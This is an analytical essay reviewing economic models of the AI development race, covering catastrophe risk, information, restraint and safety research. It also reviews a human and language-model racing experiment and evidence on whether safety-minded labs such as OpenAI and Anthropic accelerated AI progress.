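Now suppose one developer thinks its own AI has a 55% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50% chance. To that developer, letting the rival go first seems to add five percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, an expected cost of 0.05 × $100 billion = $5 billion. Tan calls this the saviour premium. The developer now wants to go first if AGI is worth more than (10 − 5) ÷ 0.55, or about $9 billion. If a catastrophe would cost $200 billion instead of $100 billion, the premium doubles and the threshold falls to zero. The greater fear of catastrophe makes the developer more eager to deploy, and it now wants to go first if AGI is worth anything to it at all.

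The developer's reasoning is sound if it is right about its rival and the rival is about to deploy. It goes wrong if each side believes it is the safer one, because both then rush to protect the world from the other. It can also go wrong if only one side believes this and is correct, because rushing can erase its safety advantage. In Tan's model, the chance that an AI is safe rises with the time spent on research. Suppose a careful developer would reach 60% after two years and a careless one 50%. If each year of research removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, the careful developer would reach only about 37% after one year. If it deployed a year early to get ahead of its rival, its system would be more dangerous than the one it was trying to prevent.

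Tan names Amodei, Musk and Altman as leaders who have justified acceleration in this way. Amodei would dispute this, since he rejects that reading of the race to the top. The trap applies most clearly to a developer that thinks safety depends on it being first. A developer that wants only enough success to influence others could let a rival pass it, though it would lose some influence.

The model may also overstate how hopeless the race is. It has two competitors, and the loser gets almost nothing. If the loser got half the prize, the rush to deploy would disappear. Tan's calculation also assumes that if one competitor holds back, the rival deploys at once with the same chance of disaster, so holding back achieves nothing. If the rival needed another year, waiting would give both sides time for safety research. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that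 can watch each other and change speed at any time, and finds that a high enough risk rules out endless racing.

### What rivals know about each other

A careful developer that publishes detailed reports on its models also tells its rivals how far ahead or behind they are. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that this knowledge can make the race more dangerous. The table below shows the average risk of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when enmity is 0.5 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

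| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

If no team knows where it stands in the race, a team can't tell whether cutting precautions would win it the race or just add danger to a race it would have won anyway. Adding teams still raises the risk, because a team's precautions matter only if it wins, and more rivals make that less likely. If every team knows where all the teams stand, the danger comes from close finishes, which are more common with more teams. The average lead is a third of the largest possible lead with two teams, but a sixth with five.

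When each team knows only its own capability, however, adding teams can lower the risk. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. If capabilities range from 0 to 4, so that skill matters much more than cutting corners, the risk is about 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

These results assume that the team with the highest score is certain to win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops that assumption in a model of two states competing for a dangerous military technology. It adds a measure of how reliably a better score leads to victory, called "decisiveness". A team that is 0.1 ahead has a 62% chance of winning when decisiveness is 5 and a 99% chance when it is 50. As decisiveness grows without limit, the model gives the same results as *Racing to the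 Precipice*.

The effect of knowing a rival's capability depends on how large the gap is. When two states learn they are far apart, both can relax, because cutting corners wouldn't change the result, but when they learn they are close, both cut back sharply on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In one set of calculations with high enmity, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous of the two at a decisiveness of about 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives roughly a 65% chance of winning. They expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and to rise as the path becomes clearer. Openness about capabilities might therefore have calmed competition in the early years of AI and might intensify it near the end.

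Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with historical races. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping the United States would think it was beaten and give way. The Americans couldn't check, and their fear of a missile gap led them to build more than 1,000 long-range missiles by 1965. Also in 1957, the Soviet Union, which was only slightly ahead, publicly demonstrated its lead by launching Sputnik, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. These examples fit the theory but don't test it, because the researchers chose them as illustrations.

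In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, competitors find it harder to slow down together when they can keep their latest capabilities secret until deployment, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival responds. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that faster detection of a rival's decision to stop doesn't always help. If two firms only partly trust each other, faster detection reduces what each loses by waiting for the other to stop first, so an agreement to stop immediately can break down, although very fast detection restores it.

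Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's technology can cause a disaster as well as the winner's. This makes the race more dangerous, both because there are two sources of risk and because each state takes fewer precautions, knowing they protect it less when the other side's system might fail anyway. A newcomer too far behind to threaten the leader does no harm in *Racing to the Precipice*, but here it could make the leader less careful by having a dangerous system of its own.

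Finally, they consider the possibility that some states mind a disaster less than others, and suggest that autocracies may be among them. A democracy racing an autocracy then takes fewer precautions than it would against another democracy, because its rival is cutting corners. If companies behave the same way, a careful developer becomes less careful when it competes with careless ones. We then couldn't reliably predict what it will do in a tight race from how it treated its models when it had no close rival.

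## Whether rivals slow down when one developer holds back

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange. Without an agreement, a careful developer can still hold back alone and hope that its rivals feel less need to hurry. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a convincing commitment to go slowly should have this effect. The size of the effect would depend on what rivals gain from speed, what they can see, and what they believe about one another.

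### What a month of delay has to be worth

Gan imagines three equally advanced developers going through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can do the engineering work of AI research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides what share of its computing power to spend on capability research, which makes its models more capable. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. At full speed, developers spend 50% on capability research, the period lasts 18 months, and there is a 75% chance of catastrophe before it ends.

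Some of the danger comes from running powerful models, and some from training stronger ones that nobody understands yet. Safety knowledge reduces both. It builds up over time, so a developer that goes slowly knows more when it reaches each new level of capability. In Gan's model, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level to about 36% of what it would have been. But going slowly also means the world spends longer with each dangerous system, so it would only add to the danger if researchers learned nothing about safety in the meantime.

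A developer therefore has to decide whether another month of delay removes enough danger to be worth it. Gan measures danger as a running total that grows with exposure. A total of 0.1 means roughly a 10% chance of catastrophe, and a total of 1.39 means 75%. The "hurdle" is the smallest cut in this total that would make a developer accept one more month of delay.

If a common rule sets the same pace for all three, the hurdle is 0.25% a month, or a cut of 0.0025 in the total. Nobody gains or loses ground, so waiting only delays profits, which Gan assumes developers discount by 3% a year.

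A developer that decides for itself has two further reasons not to wait:

- It creates only a third of the danger. If it alone slows down by a month, it removes a third of the danger that the same delay by all three would remove, but it bears the full 0.25% cost of later profits. It will wait only if a month's delay by everyone would remove at least 3 × 0.25 = 0.75%.
- It falls behind. Gan assumes that half of the industry's eventual value is a prize for commercial leadership, and that a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. Losing a month costs a developer about 2.5% of what it expects to earn. Because its own delay removes only a third of the danger, this adds 3 × 2.5 = 7.5% to the hurdle.

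These add up to a hurdle of about 8.3% a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. The racing developers keep spending 50% of their compute on capability research. A common rule would cut that to 0.06%, lengthen the takeoff period to 69 months and reduce the risk of catastrophe to 6%.

Gan also removes the two reasons one at a time. If speed no longer affected who won the prize, developers would spend 0.33% on capability research and the risk would be 12%. If each developer instead took full account of the danger from its own research but still competed for the prize, they would spend 3.1% and the risk would be 33%. The second case roughly describes three conscientious developers who still want to win. The risk would be much lower than with ordinary racers, but more than five times as high as under a common rule.

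### When one of the three almost stops

To test restraint by a single developer, Gan fixes one developer's spending on capability research and works out how the other two would respond.

| Careful developer's spending on capability research | Each rival's spending | Risk of catastrophe | Risk if all three did what the careful one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of compute | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
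| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

When the careful developer almost stops, its rivals slow down, but they still spend 35% of their compute on capability research. The risk falls by 18 percentage points, about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve.

Little of that reduction comes from the rivals' response. The careful developer was creating a third of the danger, so if its rivals had stayed at 50%, the risk would still have fallen to about 61%. Their slowdown lowers it by only four more percentage points. By Gan's formula, a developer that holds back this far has only about a 1% chance of winning the prize, so closing down would have nearly the same effect on the race. This is a problem for the counterbalance claim, since any benefit from taking part has to come from things Gan's test leaves out, such as research that makes other developers' models safer.

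Rivals can also speed up when one developer holds back. In a race between N equally advanced developers, if one holds back slightly, the others slow down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each developer keeps whether or not it wins. With two developers, any prize is large enough. With three, the prize must be more than three times what each keeps, and with five, more than fifteen times.

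When one developer drops back, each rival is more likely to win, so it has more to lose from a catastrophe and more reason to be careful. But rivals can also have more reason to hurry. If one of three level developers drops out of contention, the other two are in a nearly even contest, where a month's head start shifts the odds more than before. The first effect is stronger when the prize makes up most of what a developer hopes to earn. In Gan's main case, the prize is three times what each developer keeps anyway, and the two effects balance exactly, so a tiny step back has no effect on rivals. They slow down noticeably only when the careful developer gives up a great deal.

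The number of competitors matters more than one competitor's restraint. In Gan's calculations, two racing developers would each spend 11% of their compute on capability research, with a 53% risk. Four would each spend 95%, the most the model allows, with an 81% risk. Gan keeps the industry's total danger at any given pace the same in both cases, so the increase comes entirely from stronger competition.

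Gan finds that if every developer published all its capability findings immediately, developers would choose the same slow pace that a common rule would impose. Nobody could get ahead, and each developer's research would bring everyone's dangerous systems closer, including its own. This is nearly the reverse of Alexander's worry in 2015 that publishing would help Dr. Amoral overtake Dr. Good. But a delay before publication would restore some of the head start, and foreign rivals could use the findings while publishing nothing themselves.

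### How much weight the numbers can bear

Gan describes the inputs as illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% risk come from a worked example by Lifland's AI Futures Project, which chose them by judgement. Gan then set the value of a head start so that the three developers would choose to spend 50% on capability research. The 8.3% hurdle is therefore what the prize and the shared danger would have to add up to if developers raced that hard despite such a large risk. It doesn't measure how much any company values a month.

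If the risk at full speed is 25%, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7% a month, about seven times the hurdle under a common rule. A common rule then cuts the risk to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main case. Gan doesn't repeat the test of one developer's restraint for this lower risk. If the rivals didn't react, the earlier arithmetic would give a risk of about 18.5%.

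The model also fails when the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because no value of a head start would then make 50% the best choice for racing developers. A shorter period concentrates the danger into fewer months, which makes getting through it quickly more attractive. This reasoning depends on the optimistic assumption that most of the danger ends when the period does.

Some of Gan's simplifications affect what the model can show about restraint. The developers start level, whereas a real careful developer might be ahead. Money from customers doesn't affect their decisions. Only the developers' own losses from a catastrophe count, so even the common rule sets the pace that is best for them, which might be too fast for everyone else. Each developer also chooses one pace for the whole period, so it can't slow down after seeing a rival do so. A company trying to lead by example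 would be counting on that response.

### When each developer suspects that the other will never stop

Fudenberg and Koh allow for this in *Racing to Ruin*. In the paper, two developers advance at the same speed until each decides to stop, and neither can restart. A more advanced model brings more profit to its owner and less to its rival. The danger comes from developing the technology rather than using it, so it disappears once both have stopped.

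If two rival developers can each see at once when the other stops, the race between them ends. They eventually reach a point where going further isn't worth the danger, even for a developer whose rival has already stopped. A developer that stops at that point knows its rival will see this and stop too. This doesn't require generosity, but each developer has to be sure that the other sees the danger the same way and will respond.

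This reasoning is weaker when news travels slowly. A developer that stops first earns less while its rival pulls ahead, and it still faces the danger from the rival's research. If the news takes too long to arrive, neither may find it worthwhile to stop, and both can go on racing until disaster strikes. If news travels quickly, they always stop, though each would prefer the other to stop first. They then overshoot the sensible stopping point by at most roughly the time the news takes to arrive.

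In *Racing to Ruin*'s numerical example, delay alone does little to discourage a developer from stopping. If the unit of time is a year, racing leads to disaster after one year on average, yet a developer that completely trusts its rival will stop unless news of its decision would take more than 15 years on average to reach the rival. Stopping together is worth so much more than racing that even a small chance of the rival responding in time is enough to justify stopping.

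Mistrust changes this. Suppose each developer thinks the other may be a fanatic who will never stop, whatever happens. Measured in years of current profit, the example gives these values:

- If both stop now, each gets 10.
- If both race until disaster, each gets about 1.2.
- If one stops and the other never does, the one that stopped gets about 0.7.

Fudenberg and Koh find three zones of trust. The boundaries below follow from their formulas, assuming news of a stop takes two years on average to arrive.

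| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both race until disaster |
| About 9% to 17% | Both may stop at once, or both may race until disaster |
| Above about 17% | Two developers willing to stop are unlikely to race forever, and become less likely to as trust rises |

In the middle zone, each developer does what it expects the other to do. Each is willing to stop on a certain date if both expect a joint stop then, but neither will stop first if both expect a race. A careful developer could help by announcing a date, even though it has no power over its rival.

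The boundaries are low because racing is so dangerous. By the same formulas, if racing led to disaster after 20 months on average instead of 12, developers would need about 38% trust to rule out an endless race. They have less reason to risk relying on a rival's good sense when continuing to race is less dangerous.

Faster news also makes it less risky to wait for the other side to stop first. If each developer thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop, they can agree to stop together when news takes more than about 28 months to arrive. When it takes between about seven and 28 months, every outcome is a race to disaster. When it takes less than about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile again. Modest improvements in monitoring could therefore do harm if the two sides barely trust each other.

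In this model, a developer makes the race safer if rivals believe it would stop, and its private intentions have no effect until they do. Anthropic has promised to stop if AI could not be built safely, but rivals have little basis for judging whether it would, because the company has not said what finding would make it stop.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

Real developers can slow down without stopping forever, and they often have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* accounts for both. It assumes that two developers can change speed at any time and that safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. It also assumes that disaster is possible only when the most advanced AI model exceeds what safety research can handle, and that the risk may grow as the gap widens.

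Fudenberg and Koh compare racing with "pacing", in which both developers advance only as fast as safety does. If the danger of going beyond the safe level is low, they race. If it is high, they can keep pacing but can't race forever. At intermediate levels of danger, either can happen, even though both developers would usually be better off pacing.

A developer can't get the better outcome in this middle range just by setting an example. In one case, the leader slows to a safe pace while its rival races to catch up. If the rival then slows too, both stay safe. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has gained a short period of safety and lost its lead. Its earnings are then only about 1.5% lower than if it had raced from the start. A company that cares only about profit wouldn't accept even that loss. A safety-minded developer might accept it, but doing so wouldn't secure a lasting change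 in its rival's behaviour.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to maintain. Suppose a rival sees a new model only when its developer releases it, six months after building it, and safety advances at half the developers' top speed. A developer that secretly races will have made six months of full-speed progress by the time its rival notices, while the rival will have made the equivalent of three. The rival can then start racing too, but it can't close the gap.

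Whether the threat of a race is enough to deter cheating depends on how dangerous racing is:

- At low danger, developers can't keep to a joint safe pace however short the delay before release.
- At intermediate danger, they can if the delay is shorter than a certain limit.
- At high danger, they can with any delay, because racing is too risky to be worth the lead.

In the intermediate case, the limit on delay rises quickly with the danger. With the profit figures from one of the paper's examples and a constant risk above the safe level, increasing that risk by 50% can lengthen the permissible delay about sevenfold.

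Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside a company, such as those that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host, could reveal its progress before release. This would work as it does in their model only if rivals learned what the evaluators saw, and a company may be reluctant to let them. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing a rival's position can make a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose their precautions once and can't respond to each other afterwards. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, information helps because a developer can hold back when its rival does and race if the rival cheats.

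### When safer methods make developers go faster

A careful developer might do more for its rivals' safety by giving them better methods than by holding back. The objection is that risk compensation might offset some of the benefit, and Gan's model shows how much. The table shows what happens when a month of safety research produces more knowledge for all three developers.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if developers keep their old pace | Spending on capability research after they adjust | Risk after they adjust |
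|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 75% | 50% of compute | 75% |
| 25% higher | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 50% higher | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| Doubled | 32% | 95% | 44% |

The faster race cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk, so most of the benefit remains. But even if productivity doubles, the risk is still 44%, compared with 6% under a common rule with the old methods.

Gan gets a similar result by making every developer use 25% of its compute for safety research instead of 5%. The racing developers raise the share they use for capabilities to 75%, taking the extra compute from customers, and the risk falls to about 54%. Gan therefore expects the White House accord, which sets no limit on speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

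*Racing to Ruin* has the much gloomier implication that making the technology safer can raise the chance of disaster. In its model, developers continue until the danger of going further outweighs the profit. If someone makes the technology half as dangerous at every level, they go on until it is as dangerous as it was at their old stopping point. With the figures behind one of the paper's graphs, two developers that go as far as the model permits have a 78% chance of disaster on the way. Halving the danger at each level makes them go 50% further and raises that chance to about 83%, because they race for longer and the technology is still just as dangerous when they stop.

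In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, faster safety progress makes it easier for developers to keep to a safe pace. They can advance more quickly without outpacing safety research, so they give up less by not racing. Even very fast safety progress doesn't guarantee that they will cooperate, because each may still expect the other to race.

These results differ because the developers have different choices. In *Racing to Ruin* they can only continue or stop permanently, so safety research lets them go further. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* they can match their speed to what researchers have learned. A developer that shares a method will probably do more good if it also gives its rivals some reason to stay within the method's limits. None of these models includes a rival that ignores the method altogether, as a malicious developer would.

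### What people did in a simulated race

All these predictions assume that competitors calculate their interests well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Domingos and Han, July 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. Pairs of online volunteers played rival companies. In each round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won a prize worth £2.

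Only the winner could suffer a setback, which meant losing all the money from the race. The chance of a setback was the proportion of the winner's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of a setback.

The researchers recruited 471 people and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Players chose Unsafe in 58% of decisions overall, in 64% when the maximum risk was 10%, and in about 56% when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

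In analyses that the researchers had not planned, players tended to copy each other. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the rival had done so in the previous round, depending on the statistical model. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 65% to 70% of the time after a rival did. In a different kind of analysis, planned for another purpose, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

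If copying works in both directions, a developer that behaves safely might encourage its rival to do the same. But each player's choices depended on everything earlier in the game, so the data can't show that one player's choice caused the other's.

The evidence that falling behind makes people take risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant in one of the two fullest statistical models and not significant in the other. After a player had chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, a larger lead slightly raised the player's odds of choosing Unsafe. A simpler model that didn't separate these situations also showed no sign that players who were behind took more risks.

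The rules should have made such an effect easy to find. Since only the winner could suffer a setback, a player far behind risked little by choosing Unsafe. A company trailing in a real race may be similarly tempted, but its managers would be risking much more than a few pounds.

### The same race played by language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) compared the human volunteers with language models that played the game against copies of themselves. The table gives the proportion of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds.

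| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Human volunteers | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

The models differed in how they responded to a rival. The rival's last move best predicted the choices of both people and Claude Sonnet 5. The gap between the players best predicted GPT-5-nano's choices, and the maximum risk best predicted those of two of the Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano's choices were close to the human average, but no single factor predicted them well. The Claude models' caution is not evidence about how Anthropic itself would behave in a race.

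It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked this thoroughly for only one, a small Chinese model called Qwen2.5-7B that is not in the table. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time. Presenting the same game through a different story could raise its share of Unsafe choices from zero to about a third.

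Telling GPT-5-nano what character to play also changed its choices. In races with three to five players, it chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the researchers told it to act as an executive who liked risk, it chose Unsafe 50% of the time when it was last and 63% when it was leading.

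## Whether safety-minded developers sped up AI progress

In most models of the race, an extra competitor makes the others more reckless. Measuring how much companies founded for safety have sped up the real race would require knowing what would have happened if their founders had done something else. Researchers can only look at what followed each advance, such as how long rivals took to match it and how much money they then spent. A rival that matches an advance within a few months was probably already working on something similar. But a rival that copies a published result also learns from it that the method works, and might never have funded the research to find that out itself.

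### A line of safer alternatives

| Developer | Started | Safety reason | Early money |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | Shane Legg, a co-founder, thought AI the greatest risk of the century | Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn; Google bought the company in 2014 |
| OpenAI | 2015 | A check on Google | $1 billion in pledges, a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy, $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019 |
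| Anthropic | 2021 | More care than OpenAI | Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, then $500 million from the crypto exchange FTX and $8 billion from Amazon |
| xAI | 2023 | Musk thought a "truth-seeking" AI would be safer than his rivals' | $6 billion in one round in 2024 |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Sutskever wanted to build superintelligence safely, with no other product first | $1 billion within three months |

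People who feared AI helped fund several of these companies. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gives much of his money to AI safety, backed both DeepMind and Anthropic. Yudkowsky, who now wants all such work to stop, introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel.

One of Anthropic's early investors has answered the charge that this money sped up AI by arguing that well-known AI researchers raise funds easily, so venture capitalists would otherwise have funded Anthropic from the start. That is convincing for 2021, after GPT-3 had made its creators famous, but less so for 2010, when few investors took human-level AI seriously.

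### From human feedback to GPT-3

The most serious charge against Anthropic's founders concerns their earlier work at OpenAI. In 2017 Amodei and Tom Brown, later a co-founder of Anthropic, helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the first model is trained to produce outputs that the second predicts people will prefer. The researchers used it to teach a simulated figure to do backflips, and to train a system to play Atari games with human feedback on less than 1% of its actions.

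Researchers developed training with human feedback as safety research, but the method later turned language models that only continued a text into assistants that people would pay for. Anthropic maintained in 2023 that this was real safety work that also had economic value, and that its later safety methods depended on it. Other companies had a partial substitute, because Google researchers published a way of training models on written instructions in 2021, before OpenAI used human feedback in the models it sold.

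The safety work also led to bigger models. Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. His team trained larger and larger models, and in January 2020 he, Brown, Jared Kaplan and others published the scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data, computing power and parameters. For computing power, the formula was roughly L ∝ C^(−0.05), where C is computing power and L is the model's error in predicting the next word. Ten times the computing power therefore reduces the error by about 11%.

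That is a small return for ten times the cost, but it is predictable, and people need a predictable return before they ask for a very large budget. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had already described similar regularities in 2017, but nobody had spent much money because of them.

Amodei's group at OpenAI sped up AI progress. According to Hao's book on OpenAI, Amodei pressed the company to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, when a few dozen chips still counted as a large project. Some colleagues wanted to scale up in smaller steps. Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale as fast as possible but delay releasing the model, so that it would have time to make it safe. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type.

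OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020. Amodei had not intended this and reportedly felt that Altman had misled him. His plan, an early version of the argument for using a lead to work on safety, failed because the people who had built the lead did not control how the company used it.

GPT-3 had more influence on researchers at other companies than on their managers. At Google, Jeff Dean urged his division to pool its computers and train one giant model, but management declined. DeepMind put more resources into language models. Researchers at Meta asked their company to do the same, but it did not. Huawei described a Chinese model with up to 200 billion parameters in April 2021, less than a year after the GPT-3 paper, so other companies were able to do the engineering once they had seen it done.

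### ChatGPT and the money that followed

The executives changed their minds after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google declared a "code red" and merged its two AI research divisions to build Gemini. Meta fully committed to the race, and Chinese investors began funding very large models. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for such a project before ChatGPT, because nobody could tell investors what the product would be good for.

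This is the best evidence that a company with safety-minded founders sped up the field, because the spending followed a particular release and the people who controlled the money had turned down similar requests before it. But rivals were not far behind technically. Google already had a capable chatbot that it had largely kept in-house. Anthropic had trained its first Claude in spring 2022. Meta put a chatbot online that August, and in November, two weeks before ChatGPT, it released a model for scientists that it withdrew after three days of ridicule. Rivals lacked proof that the public wanted a chatbot, but with several companies experimenting, somebody would probably have found it before long.

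Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI almost two years before ChatGPT came out. They share responsibility for the earlier models it was developed from, but not for the decision to release it.

### "Moderate accelerationists"

One critic, who admits to making a one-sided case, calls this circle of researchers "moderate accelerationists". The critic guesses that OpenAI's existence brought forward a product like ChatGPT by at least a few years, and that the group removed most of the obstacles, first by scaling up GPT and then by competing with OpenAI. The critic also argues that Microsoft's first billion-dollar investment in OpenAI depended on the group's work, because an enlarged GPT-2 that could summarise documents and answer questions won over Bill Gates, the last doubter among Microsoft's leaders, in April 2019.

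The estimate of a few years depends on the claim that nobody else would have spent so much on an unproven idea. Google's refusals support that claim. The falling price of computing counts against it, because each year a company would have had to risk less money to try the idea. By the early 2020s, a company could have trained something like GPT-3 for a few million dollars.

Falling prices also led some people at OpenAI to think that speed was good for safety. They reasoned that if developers held back while chips improved, unused computing power would build up, and whoever finally used it would make a sudden jump that nobody was ready for, so it was better to use the chips as they came. Paul Christiano, who led the work on human feedback, believes this effect was real and guesses that it outweighed all the extra safety research that people would have done had AI progressed more slowly.

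The critic replies that buying chips causes manufacturers to make more of them. Microsoft built data centres to serve OpenAI, and Nvidia expanded production to fill them, so the early spending increased the supply of computing power it was supposed to use up. A company that didn't care about safety could make the same argument for spending early. Anyone who makes it has already conceded the main point, that these researchers made AI progress faster.

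One defender of Anthropic, an employee who joined in 2021, rejected many of the critic's factual claims and called Hao an unreliable source on the company, but gave few details. Another, who shared Karnofsky's concern about who would build AI if careful people stayed away, thought that critics overvalue the small delay that staying away would gain. How worthwhile that delay would be depends on its length, which is disputed.

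### How long others took to catch up

The best data on this comes from Epoch AI, whose Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI models into one score. Epoch lists 23 models that set a record between March 2023 and June 2026, either among models that reason step by step before answering or among those that don't. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic made all 23. The table shows how long it took any other developer to beat each of five leading models' scores.

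| Model | Released | First higher score from another developer | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Llama 3.1 (Meta), July 2024 | 16 months |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot), January 2026 | 9 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max (Alibaba), May 2026 | 6 months |
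| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | February 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot), July 2026 | 5 months |

If the three leaders had disappeared overnight, the best public models would have been roughly four to sixteen months less advanced. This underestimates the effect of their being absent from the start, because their rivals already knew which methods worked and that customers would pay, and some trained on the leaders' outputs. Epoch's scores are uncertain enough to shift some of these dates by months. GPT-4's score, for example, is about 126, with a likely range of 121 to 130.

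OpenAI's o1-preview matters most for the pace of progress because it introduced models that reason at length before answering. Since then, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, while the best score among models that don't reason this way has risen by 6. DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, matched o1-preview in four months. OpenAI had published little about how its model worked, so DeepSeek was probably already working on a similar method.

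Anthropic alone appears to have contributed much less to the record than the whole group did. In 2024 Claude 3 Opus held the highest score for six weeks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet held it for twelve, before OpenAI passed each of them. OpenAI and Google then set every overall record until June 2026. If Anthropic had released no models and everyone else's release dates had stayed the same, the best public model would never have been more than about twelve weeks behind its actual level.

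The other dates might well have changed. Claude 3 Opus was the first rival model to match GPT-4, eleven weeks before Google did, and that may have hurried OpenAI. But Anthropic's founders took much of the GPT-3 team with them when they left OpenAI, which may have slowed it down. Companies rarely publish the reasons for their release dates or budgets, so outsiders can't tell which effect was larger.

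### The Claude that Anthropic held back

The strongest evidence of restraint is that Anthropic had the first Claude chatbot before ChatGPT existed and kept it back for safety research. Anthropic also said in 2023 that it generally kept its capabilities research unpublished to avoid speeding up progress, and that it tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating what its strongest models could do.

ChatGPT came out six to eight months after Anthropic trained Claude. If releasing Claude earlier would have set off the same rush of investment, Anthropic delayed the boom by about half a year, much to its own disadvantage. That assumption is generous, since Anthropic was a small company that few people had heard of. But half a year is as long as most of the delays in the table above, and Anthropic gained nothing obvious from waiting.

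Several people thought Anthropic had promised more than this. Moskovitz and an FTX executive both believed, after talking with Amodei, that the company had committed not to advance the frontier. An outside researcher who spoke to him in October 2022 understood that Anthropic would build models as strong as anyone's for its research, but would release only second-best ones and wait for another developer to release first. Some employees later said this had been a priority at the time but never a commitment.

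For a while, Anthropic's releases fitted that policy. Claude 2 scored about 120 on Epoch's index in July 2023, when GPT-4 already stood at 126. But a company that couldn't build a better model would have had the same record. And in an investor pitch that leaked in April 2023, a month after Anthropic wrote that it didn't want to speed up progress, the company had already proposed spending $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than any then available.

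The policy was first seriously tested in early 2024, when Anthropic released a model that slightly outscored GPT-4. One defender argued that doing a little better on selected tests, a year after GPT-4, hardly accelerates anything. Another commenter replied that rivals respond to the appearance of being overtaken as much as to the size of the gap. By then the AI boom was well under way, so holding back was less useful than it had been in 2022. Anthropic could have given that as its reason for changing course, but it never publicly explained the change to the investors who thought they had a promise.

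### Anthropic at the front in 2026

Anthropic took the overall record in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, though by less than a point. The lead was still changing hands in the autumn. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score and that Google's newest model was close behind.

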